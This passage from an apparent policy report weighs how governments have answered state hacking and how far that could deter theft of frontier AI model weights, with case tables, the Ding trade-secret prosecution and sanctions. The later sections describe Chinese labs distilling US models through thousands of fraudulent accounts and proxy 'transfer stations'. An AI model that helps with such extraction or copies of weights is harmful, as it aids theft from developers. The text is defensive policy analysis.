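The Strategist notes that the Chinese idea of state security explicitly includes economic security, which makes the line between commercial and security espionage even harder to draw. The US presidential memorandum of March 2018 described the stolen information as supporting both China's military modernization and its economic development (Federal Register, 2018). If one theft can serve both purposes, a ban that depends on intent is very difficult to apply.

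A spy agency might steal a model for its own use and pass it to a domestic company a year later, once a newer model has replaced it. Whether the theft violated the agreement depends on what the government intended at the time, and the later transfer is only indirect evidence of that.

The 2015 agreement still has a little value against the theft of AI weights. If a state-owned company openly sold access to a copied model, and the developer could prove the copying, the violation would be about as clear as possible. A government that cared about keeping its word would therefore have one more reason to use the copy only within its agencies.

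### Whether the promise still counts

Neither government seems to have formally withdrawn from the agreement. It was never legally binding, so its practical force depends on whether either still expects the other to follow it. In 2018 the State Department was still "closely monitoring China's adherence", according to Inside Cybersecurity, and Rosenstein was asking China to honor its commitment. Geller, reporting on the APT10 charges for Politico, described the deal as dead. In a December 2025 filing to the US trade representative, the Washington think tank ITIF (2025) listed Xi's 2015 statement among China's broken promises.

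China has less reason to disown the promise, because it has admitted nothing and can keep endorsing the rule while denying each accusation. The United States gives up little by following the rule, since Obama said around the time of the agreement that American agencies did not spy for companies' profit anyway. The G20 text still stands, but *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, a later briefing note to G20 leaders, concluded that the threat was more significant than ever. Since 2018 Americans have mostly cited the promise as evidence of China's bad faith, and few appear to expect it to prevent theft.

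## When governments punish state hacking and when they hold back

In the summer of 2015, American officials threatened China with sanctions over commercial hacking but chose not to punish it for the far larger theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The president, the country and the period were the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from the kind of theft or the drawbacks of each response.

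A state that is thinking about stealing AI weights has to guess at such choices. They determine both r, the chance of a response, and L, the loss it adds, and both have varied a great deal:

| Case | What the hackers got | Public blame | Penalty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Emails and unreleased films | FBI named North Korea after 25 days | Sanctions on ten people and three organizations, two weeks later | Bank theft in 2016, WannaCry in 2017 |
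| OPM, 2015 | Files on 21.5 million people | Officials suspected China but never formally accused it | None in public | China blamed criminals; similar thefts continued |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Data from nine US agencies and about 100 companies | US named Russia after 4 months | Ten expulsions and financial sanctions, the same day | The same hackers struck again within weeks |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Access to tens of thousands of organizations' email servers | US and allies named China after 4½ months | None at the time | Chinese hackers read US officials' email in 2023 |
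| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Phone records and some officials' calls | US named China within weeks | Sanctions on one company in January 2025 | FBI counted victims in 80 countries by August 2025 |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency | FBI named North Korea after 5 days | A request that exchanges block the money | North Korean thefts continued |

The accused state, or hackers working for it, kept hacking after every one of these cases. The penalties may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how much hacking there would have been without them. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, likewise find it unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced attacks on Western infrastructure.

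### Spying that the victim also does

In June 2015 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), and added that American spies would not have hesitated to do the same. The administration then decided against a formal accusation. The *Washington Post* reported that one reason was reluctance to reveal American evidence. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), a study of American charges against foreign hackers, gives another reason. Officials treated the theft as traditional espionage because Chinese intelligence was the likely culprit and never released the files. In 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese national, for hacking three companies with a variant of the rare malware that investigators had linked to the OPM breach, but the charges did not mention OPM.

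SolarWinds was espionage too, and the United States did punish it. On the day it formally accused Russia, it expelled ten members of the Russian diplomatic mission, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the issuer. The White House objected mainly to the method. The hackers' code could have disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems, and most of the victims who had to pay for the cleanup were private companies. The package also answered Russian interference in the 2020 election, so it is hard to tell how the United States would have punished SolarWinds alone. Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return, and in May the same hackers sent malicious emails through an account belonging to the US government's aid agency.

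AI weights belong to companies, which probably makes a response more likely than it was for OPM. In February 2020, American prosecutors charged four Chinese army officers with hacking the credit-reporting company Equifax and taking personal data on nearly half of all Americans. A spy could use that data much as they could use the OPM files, but the victim was a company, and the charges also covered proprietary business information (Bund 2020, *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*). A weight theft would resemble the Equifax case, so prosecutors would probably bring charges if they had the evidence. It is less certain that the government would go further, because quietly copying one company's model would not endanger thousands of bystanders.

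### When punishment would disrupt trade

In July 2021, an unusually broad group of governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, blamed hackers working with China's Ministry of State Security for the Microsoft Exchange breach, and NATO issued its first condemnation of Chinese hacking. No sanctions followed, although the United States had imposed them on Russia three months earlier for SolarWinds. The Exchange hackers had been at least as reckless as the SolarWinds hackers, because they left back doors open that other criminals could use. The United States probably responded differently in part because its trade with China was many times larger than its trade with Russia.

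The Justice Department wanted sanctions on several firms to accompany its charges in the APT10 case of December 2018, but the Treasury resisted. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, cite a report that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked the sanctions because he feared they would derail trade talks. By then Obama's sanctions order was more than three years old, and the US government had imposed sanctions over Russian, Iranian and North Korean hacking, but never over China's commercial theft.

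Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, broke into American telephone companies, where it could collect call records and listen to some conversations. It reportedly reached the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. On January 17, 2025, three days before leaving office, the Biden administration sanctioned a Sichuan company that it accused of direct involvement. The Trump administration planned to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, but dropped the plan and would not impose major new export controls, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reports that officials worried about the trade framework the two countries had agreed on in October. In the same period, Trump decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200 AI chips, with the US government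 taking a 25 percent cut.

The restraint extended beyond hacking. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports that the administration also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in US data centers before a meeting of the two presidents planned for April 2026. The truce has held since then. In late November 2026, a week after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept open the option to retaliate while it waited to see how the United States would enforce new chip rules (The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026)). Western manufacturers need those metals, so China can respond to an American penalty with export curbs that hurt American industry.

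Trade therefore affects deterrence in two opposite ways. A state that sells a lot to the victim would lose more if punished, which raises L, but punishing it would also hurt the victim more, which lowers r. In the earlier invented example, deterring the state required a potential loss of about $33 billion when r was 0.3. If a trade truce cuts r to 0.1, the chance of punishment falls from 14.4 to 4.8 percent, and the loss needed to deter the state rises to $100 billion.

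Holding back may be temporary. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Axios that earlier administrations also toned down their actions against China during economic negotiations, and that charges, visa restrictions and offensive hacking all remained available. The United States can also bear heavy costs when it wants to, as its 2018 tariffs on China showed. But Goldsmith and Williams note that Trump's focus on the trade deficit, and the many other demands attached to the tariffs, made their connection to hacking less clear. Such a penalty is a weak deterrent because the thief cannot tell whether stealing less would have reduced it.

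The United States shelved sanctions after spies reportedly reached the president's own phone. It would therefore struggle to convince China that it would give up a trade deal over stolen AI weights, even though a leading model might matter more to it than phone records.

### Evidence, allies and friends

Fear of exposing sources sometimes delays a response instead of preventing it. Hinck and Maurer were puzzled that the United States had charged nobody over NotPetya, destructive Russian malware that cost companies billions in 2017. They suspected that prosecutors wanted to protect intelligence sources. The United States brought charges in October 2020, more than three years after the attack.

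A government may also worry about exposing its own hackers to prosecution. Hinck and Maurer warned that other countries could copy the American practice of charging individual officers. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three alleged US National Security Agency employees on a wanted list, accusing them of hacking the Asian Winter Games.

Most American allies accuse other states of hacking, and charge the hackers, much less often than the United States does. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 accusations by four governments: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. Germany issued an arrest warrant in 2020 for a Russian officer accused of hacking its parliament, but Swedish prosecutors dropped a case against Russian officers because the officers had acted for their government.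 Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, gives both examples and finds no obvious reason why the United States is so unusual.

The European Union needs all 27 members to agree before it can sanction anyone. Between 2019 and late 2025, it used its cyber sanctions against only 17 people and four organizations, according to RUSI, a British defense think tank. Governments often don't want to share secret evidence with 26 others. SWP, a German research institute, also found that the EU depends heavily on American and British intelligence to identify hackers. Even in the joint action on Exchange, the EU said only that the hacking had come from Chinese territory. The EU took more than five years to impose sanctions for the 2015 hack of the German parliament.

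European governments have recently become bolder about blaming and punishing states for hacking. In April 2025, France publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for the first time. In July 2026, Britain and the EU announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions, and Britain named three senior leaders of Russian military intelligence in its part (Willkie, 2026). Russia was an easy target because Europe had already cut most of its economic ties with it, and China would be harder to punish.

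Friendly states get much milder treatment. Machtiger cites a public database of 155 suspected state operations that affected American targets between 2005 and 2020. The database attributes two to Israel, one to France and one to Spain, but none of the cases Hinck and Maurer list involves these countries. Older spy scandals followed a similar pattern. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who sold secrets to Israel, spent 30 years in prison, but Israel apologized and remained an ally. In 2013, reports emerged that the United States had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. After Germany also discovered suspected American spies in its agencies, it asked the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave. Prosecutors later dropped the phone case for lack of evidence.

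An ally that stole weights would probably face a private complaint, the prosecution of any insider who had helped and perhaps an expulsion. But unlike China and Russia, it receives American intelligence and can usually buy American chips freely, and the United States could reduce both without announcing a sanction. An ally also gains less from stealing because it can often buy access to the model.

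### States with little left to lose

North Korea has faced the most consistent response and has changed its behavior least. After the FBI blamed it for the Sony attack, the United States sanctioned ten North Koreans and three organizations in January 2015, but this added little because the country was already under heavy sanctions. When American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok in 2018, his government said no such person existed.

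Attribution became much faster over the following decade. The FBI took 25 days to blame North Korea for the Sony hack, but only five to blame it for the February 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange. Faster attribution did not help deter North Korea, because the penalties that followed added little.

The former officials at RUSI's meeting said that sanctions and seizures had made it far harder for North Korea to turn stolen cryptocurrency into usable money. But a copied model doesn't need laundering, so North Korea could use one immediately, limited mainly by a shortage of chips.

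According to RUSI's participants, sanctions have affected countries differently. Iranian hackers lost access to Western technology and financial services, which limited what they could do. Some Russian intelligence officers won praise at home for appearing on an American sanctions list. Sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had little direct effect, but the threat of broader economic measures had some influence on the 2015 agreement.

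Of the states that might want a frontier model, China could be hurt most by a serious penalty, but it is also the most able to retaliate. Russia has lost much of its Western trade since invading Ukraine in 2022, so it has less to lose from new penalties than it did at the time of SolarWinds, and its position is now closer to North Korea's. If that trade recovered, Russia would be easier to deter.

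### What criminal charges have achieved

Charging the hackers has become the standard American response when the drawbacks of sanctions seem too great. Hinck and Maurer count 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals since 2014. In some of these, prosecutors did not allege a state role, so Hinck and Maurer inferred it. Seven cases involved Chinese hackers, seven Iranians, six Russians, three Syrians and one a North Korean. Police had arrested 6 percent of the accused (five or six people), and no case named a high-ranking official.

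Machtiger, who counts only state-affiliated hackers, finds 15 indictments, compared with 155 suspected operations in the database, or about one for every ten. This is a rough guide to how often American prosecutors respond. Some indictments cover several operations, and prosecutors only began charging state hackers in 2014, which would make the true rate higher. But the database omits operations that nobody discovered or made public, which would make it lower.

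Prosecutors have brought more charges since then. The U.S. Department of Justice charged seven hackers linked to the Chinese government in March 2024, and that September it charged five Russian military intelligence officers and a civilian. In March 2025 it charged 12 Chinese nationals, including the i-Soon employees (Fortune, 2025). One of the 25 people charged in these three cases was already facing charges. The FBI listed ten of the Chinese defendants as wanted, and the State Department offered $10 million for information on where they were (The Record).

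The few arrests seem to matter. In June 2014, a month after the charges against five Chinese army officers, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers find files on American aircraft. Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took this arrest more seriously than the charges against the officers. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States, which accused him of taking part in the Exchange hack for the Ministry of State Security. Such arrests give hackers a reason to avoid travelling to Europe. But governments also give up prisoners in negotiations. An Iranian who pleaded guilty to stealing software from a Vermont engineering company received a pardon during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear program.

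Defenders of the policy argue that charges are useful even without arrests. Accused hackers can no longer travel safely, and publishing their names can help others identify their colleagues. After the United States and its allies named several Russian officers in 2018, outside researchers used vehicle registrations to identify 305 possible members of the same intelligence agency. John Hultquist of FireEye told WGBH (2019) that companies under attack can also learn the hackers' methods from the charges. Charges also give allies public evidence to act on. About a dozen governments supported the United States when it accused APT10, and Hinck and Maurer see this as a contribution to a norm against commercial theft.

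Goldsmith and Williams called the strategy "a magnificent failure". China was gaining billions of dollars from hacking, so they doubted that a travel ban on a few officers could influence its leaders. They argued that the norm did not exist, because states constantly broke it with few consequences. They also thought that publicity could backfire, because a government that announces a huge theft and then does almost nothing shows every other potential thief that it is defenseless. Hinck and Maurer mention a related danger. When Israeli day-care centers began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. A state might likewise decide that a good model is worth a few indictments.

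The evidence on whether indictments deter state hackers is mixed. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in 2019 that state hacking showed no sign of diminishing after the indictments (Federal Times, 2019). But Bund cites CrowdStrike's finding that three Chinese groups, APT1, APT3 and APT10, stopped operating in their original form after charges described their methods. Iranian, Russian and North Korean groups responded less. Mandiant's report had already exposed the methods of APT1, the army unit in the 2014 indictment, 15 months before the charges, so publicity may have had more effect than the indictment. Having to rebuild a team and its tools is a real setback, but other Chinese groups continued the work.

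Nguyen's dissertation, *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (2022), offers an explanation for the mixed results. Nguyen argues that charges work by labeling hackers and their governments as criminals, which defeats the purpose of an operation meant to win status but matters little to thieves who want money. The case studies include North Korea's bank robbers, whom charges did not deter, and a Chinese group called APT40, which kept operating after the United States charged its members on the day of the Exchange statement. The theory is hard to test because outsiders have to infer motives from the same behavior the theory is meant to explain. If it is right, charges would embarrass a government that presented a stolen model as a national achievement but would matter much less to an intelligence agency that kept its copy secret.

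### Disrupting hackers instead of threatening them

In 2018, US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking organization, adopted a different approach called persistent engagement. The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who developed much of the theory, argue that deterrence suits nuclear weapons but not computer networks, where rivals are in contact every day. A single intrusion is usually too small to justify severe retaliation, so hackers don't believe threats of it, but many small intrusions add up to a serious loss. Cyber Command therefore tries to enter the hackers' networks, learn what they are preparing, and disable or publish their tools before the hackers can use them. The Pentagon calls this "defend forward".

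Disrupting hackers' operations makes theft more expensive and less likely to succeed. It works even against a thief who does not fear punishment, so it could be useful against North Korea. Governments can also disrupt hackers without announcing it, so disruption may damage trade less than sanctions would.

There is little public evidence about government operations to disrupt foreign hacking and disinformation. Bund describes the first publicly reported operation of this kind outside an armed conflict, Synthetic Theology, in which US Cyber Command tried to stop Russian disinformation around the 2018 US elections. On election day, it reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. The FBI did similar work at home in April 2021, when it deleted, with a court's permission, back doors that hackers had left on hundreds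 of Microsoft Exchange servers in the United States.

Hackers often return after governments disrupt their operations. Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) studied the criminals, companies and activists who hack for Russia in *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*. They found some evidence that disrupting these groups' servers and finances had significantly reduced ransomware. But members of broken-up groups joined new ones or changed methods, because the companies that hosted their servers and moved their money mostly survived. Hakmeh and colleagues recommend targeting those companies with criminal charges, sanctions and disruption, timed to reinforce one another.

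When the policy was new, Goldsmith and Williams objected that nobody outside the government could tell whether it was working, and that almost daily reports of new state hacking gave reason to doubt it. They also argued that secret retaliation cannot deter third parties, who see no response from the victim. Later operations only partly resolve the first objection, because the public still hears mainly about the ones officials choose to reveal.

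Persistent engagement works less well against the theft of AI weights than against ordinary espionage. When spies steal a little from hundreds of companies, stopping half of the operations saves roughly half of the secrets, but a state needs to steal the weights only once. In the earlier example of ten attempts with a one-in-five chance each, stopping five in advance lowers the chance of at least one success only from 89 to 67 percent. Disruption would help more if Cyber Command could find the particular team preparing the theft, but breaking into that team's network to stop it may also leave American spies unable to see what the team does next.

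American policy has combined disruption with punishment since 2018, when the first Trump administration's National Cyber Strategy promised to deter hackers with "all instruments of national power". The second Trump administration also promised to strike back at state hackers. In December 2025 Axios reported that the administration's forthcoming cyber strategy was five pages long, which would leave little room to explain how the government would respond to different thefts. Congress was then preparing to give Cyber Command millions more for its operations, while sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacks remained on hold.

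## The American response to copied models and stolen AI secrets

No government has yet had to answer a confirmed theft of AI weights, but the United States has responded to two similar things. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied secret files about the computers on which the company trains its AI. Chinese companies have also, according to American officials, distilled American models by training their own on the answers. These responses are a better guide to current American policy than the hacking cases of the 2010s, because they are recent and concern AI. Neither case is a theft of weights by a state, though, and the differences matter:

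| | Ding's files | Distillation | State theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | Plans for chips, networks and training software | A model that imitates some of the original's behavior | The original model |
| How | An employee copies documents | Customers ask millions of questions through disguised accounts | Hackers or an insider copy the files |
| Who benefits first | The founder of a startup | AI companies | A government |
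| What the owner can do once it notices | Very little | Close the accounts | Very little |

Ding's files would have helped someone build a data center like Google's, but they contained no trained model. A distiller gets only a model's answers, which developers sell to millions of other customers.

### Ding's files and the missing link to China's government

Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in May 2022. He pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Some of the documents described chips that Google had designed to gain an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to buy less from Nvidia.

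While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and spent five months in China helping it raise money. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. That December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. American authorities arrested him in March 2024.

Prosecutors charged him with two crimes under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Theft of trade secrets, the lesser crime, requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically and carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government, "instrumentality" or agent. An instrumentality is any organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, according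 to *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A person who knowingly buys a stolen trade secret can also be guilty, so a manager at a state-owned laboratory who knowingly bought stolen weights could face the same charge as the thief.

Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that "espionage" implies a government that sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech* (2025). He ruled that espionage does not require a government to have taken part in the theft or the thief to have disclosed anything, and that the benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical. But prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese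 government or knew that it would. A benefit to China as a country, or to Ding's own career, would not be enough.

On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft. The Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* that he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". On August 20, Chhabria decided that the evidence did not support that claim. He threw out all seven espionage convictions and left the seven for theft in place, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

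The prosecutors' main problem was that Ding had finished uploading the files in the spring of 2023, but they could show he was planning to work with Chinese state bodies only from that autumn. Late that year he also applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's government, promising to help China build internationally competitive computing power. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to work out what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. The December download came after those plans, but prosecutors had never argued to the jury that it was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this with a few sentences.

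In his August ruling, Chhabria also found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He concluded that by late 2023 Ding had developed only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his theft conviction. Prosecutors can win such cases. The Second Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Ding's acquittal rested partly on how prosecutors presented their case, which they could do better next time.

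The same gap could appear in a theft of weights, for example if an employee copied a model for a private startup and a Chinese ministry became the startup's customer a year later. Prosecutors might argue that anyone who takes a frontier model to a Chinese company must know that the government will benefit. Chhabria's distinction between China and its government suggests that he would want more evidence. A link to the government would be much easier to prove against military hackers, but prosecutors would struggle to arrest them.

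The Ding case is a poor guide to how quickly a company would notice stolen weights. Ding copied files for almost a year, but they were 14,000 pages of text, which takes up very little space and, unlike a frontier model, can be pasted into a notes application. An insider who tried to move terabytes would probably be noticed much sooner, if the company monitored for large transfers.

### A short sentence and narrow sanctions

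On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He also imposed two years of supervised release, almost $190,000 in restitution and a small fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The theft counts alone carried a maximum of ten years each.

An employee who gave a foreign government the weights of a working frontier model would presumably face a much longer sentence than Ding. Chhabria's ruling described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported. An employee who had handed over a model could hardly make that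 argument.

A prison term punishes the employee, though, and barely affects the government that recruited them. It might deter a state indirectly by making insiders harder to recruit. In the inequality, a long sentence raises c, the cost of the operation, more than it raises L, the penalty.

On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four other Chinese entities. These were MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup investor that had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company, and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. Chhabria had acquitted Ding of the economic espionage charges two months earlier, leaving only the theft convictions, but some reports of the sanctions, including China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), still described him as convicted of espionage.

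The acquittal did not prevent the sanctions. They rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023, which covers foreigners who knowingly engage in, benefit from or significantly support a significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). The law does not require the department to show that any government was involved, which makes it useful for deterrence. If a state gave stolen weights to companies in its own country, the United States could punish those companies even if it could not prove who had ordered the theft.

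The law also covers investors. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the State Department designated MiraclePlus for providing financial or other support connected to the theft. The designation does not mean that MiraclePlus took any of Google's files. Other Chinese investors may now scrutinize founders who promise to rebuild an American company's technology more closely, which would make it harder to build a business on stolen secrets. This would not affect an intelligence agency, which would not need investors.

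It is hard to say how much the sanctions hurt. They bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) also reports restrictions on banking and currency transactions, and says that the entities' American assets are frozen. China Money Network, however, reports that they are on a Treasury list for sanctions that do not freeze assets. Americans have until January 19, 2027 to end most dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates, but there is no such grace period for Zhisuan.

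On any interpretation, the Chinese state lost very little. In the invented example from earlier, stealing a model brings an expected net gain of $4.8 billion, and the chances of discovery and correct attribution are 0.6 and 0.8. If the victim's government always responds, but its response costs the thief only $0.5 billion, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.8 × $0.5 billion, or $0.24 billion, a twentieth of the gain. Responding every time would not deter that theft unless the responses became much harsher.

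The sanctions also came late. The State Department acted nearly four and a half years after Ding's first upload and more than two and a half years after his arrest. A stolen frontier model would be worth almost nothing after a similar delay.

China's commerce ministry responded by promising unspecified "necessary measures," according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The sanctions came during the trade truce and about a month before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so the truce evidently does not rule out every penalty. But a startup and its investors are easy targets, and the larger Chinese AI companies have fared better.

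### Naming the distillers without punishing them

Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft of trade secrets* (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy, legitimate customer could easily reach, so the pattern becomes suspicious only when someone connects the accounts.

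In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused China of distillation on an industrial scale. It also committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls this an unusual arrangement between a government and private companies.

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory, AA26-251A, that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since 2024 and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's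 Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account of the practice so far.

Accusing a government of being aware of a company's actions is much weaker than accusing it of directing them. Awareness does not make a government legally responsible for what a private company does, and arguably does not breach the 2015 agreement either. The United States therefore blamed six companies by name but left the Chinese state room to deny responsibility. American officials could accuse the state directly if a Chinese intelligence service stole weights itself, but they might again be able to allege only awareness if a contractor stole them and sold the copy.

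The agencies also concluded from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The scale alone doesn't fully support that conclusion. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from distillation would be a small part of the total, although a model can learn far more per token from a better model's answers than from ordinary web pages. A company that asks many questions evidently finds the answers useful, but the number of questions doesn't show how good its models would be without them.

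Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in response to the advisory that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when distillation attacks "cross the line into IP theft". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American technology. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and the foreign ministry called them unfounded.

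A press report from June made that threat less convincing. According to the report, officials had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, but the administration held the additions back to avoid friction with Beijing. If so, Bessent was threatening in September to use a penalty that the government had recently approved but chosen not to impose. The sanctions that followed in October targeted the entities linked to Ding and included none of the six companies.

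This is more worrying for deterrence than most of the older hacking cases, because attribution had apparently succeeded. The agencies were willing to publicly name the companies they blamed. In the inequality, q and a were both high, but the threatened penalty did not follow at once, which suggests that r is low for serious penalties against large Chinese companies.

Another explanation for the delay is that distillation may not be illegal. CNN notes that it can be a legitimate research technique, and Bessent's wording implies that some of it is not theft. A developer's weights are a trade secret, but a model's answers are harder to call secret once the developer has sent them to a customer, even one who lied about who they were. The law behind the October sanctions covers only trade secrets, so it applies more easily to stolen weights than to distillation.

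Another possible reason is that sanctions could hurt American businesses. Chinese open models are increasingly popular because they are cheap and easy to customize. If the US government cut off their developers completely, American companies might complain. This would be less of a concern if the culprit were an intelligence service.

The administration may also have preferred to keep the penalties as a threat to bargain with, since Trump was due to host Xi later that September. China's negotiators would then have to guess whether the United States was waiting for the right moment or did not intend to act.

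The United States would probably respond more strongly to a theft of weights than it has to distillation, because the theft would be a single event and clearly a crime, and the loss would be easier to explain to voters. But it held back the Entity List additions reportedly to avoid friction with Beijing, and that concern would apply just as much to stolen weights. The concern is also consistent with the earlier decision to drop sanctions over Salt Typhoon.

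### Blocking access and withholding chips

A developer that spots a distiller can close the distiller's accounts the same day. It doesn't have to prove which government was behind them, persuade the Treasury to act or worry that China will restrict exports of rare metals. Closing accounts is deterrence by denial if it discourages further attempts, but it works even if the distiller keeps trying.

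Distillers can get around the blocks. The September advisory describes a gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that conceal where questions come from and evade the developers' geographic restrictions. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that the companies routed millions of requests across accounts and platforms. Developers can make this slower and more expensive, but they probably cannot stop it as long as they sell to the public.

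Even imperfect denial seems to have had an effect, whereas the threat to punish the distillers had already lost credibility before Bessent made it. In November 2026 Reuters reported that blocked access to American models and curbs on chips were slowing Chinese developers. Both restrictions applied at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. If the slowdown is substantial, the gap between the best closed models and the open ones should eventually widen.

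The American government also seems more willing to withhold chips than to punish distillation. It had reportedly shelved the Entity List additions to avoid friction, but it risked some friction in November by issuing a new chip rule only days before Trump and Xi met. A single rule is weak evidence, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Withholding chips helps the United States keep its lead however China responds, while a penalty for distillation helps mainly if it changes someone's behavior.

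Chip export controls that tighten regardless of what China does add nothing to the penalty for stealing. Trump's decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips gave the United States access it could threaten to withdraw, so an Entity List designation would now hurt a Chinese company more than it would have under a complete ban. The threat deters theft only if Chinese companies believe that they can keep buying the chips if they don't steal.

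Closing accounts would be useless against the theft of weights, because a thief with its own copy no longer needs the developer's permission to use it. A shortage of chips would still limit how widely the thief could use the copy.

Blocking distillation could make weight theft more attractive. Distillation is one of the main alternatives to a stolen copy, so blocking it raises V. If V rises from $10 billion to $15 billion in the invented example, the expected gain after costs rises from $4.8 billion to $7.3 billion, and the penalty needed to deter the theft rises from $33 billion to about $51 billion. The size of the increase in V is made up, but there is little doubt about its direction. Developers that shut out distillers should expect more attempts to steal the weights, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group already listed in September 2026 among the "high-value targets" for espionage.

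## Whether weight theft could lead to retaliation or conflict

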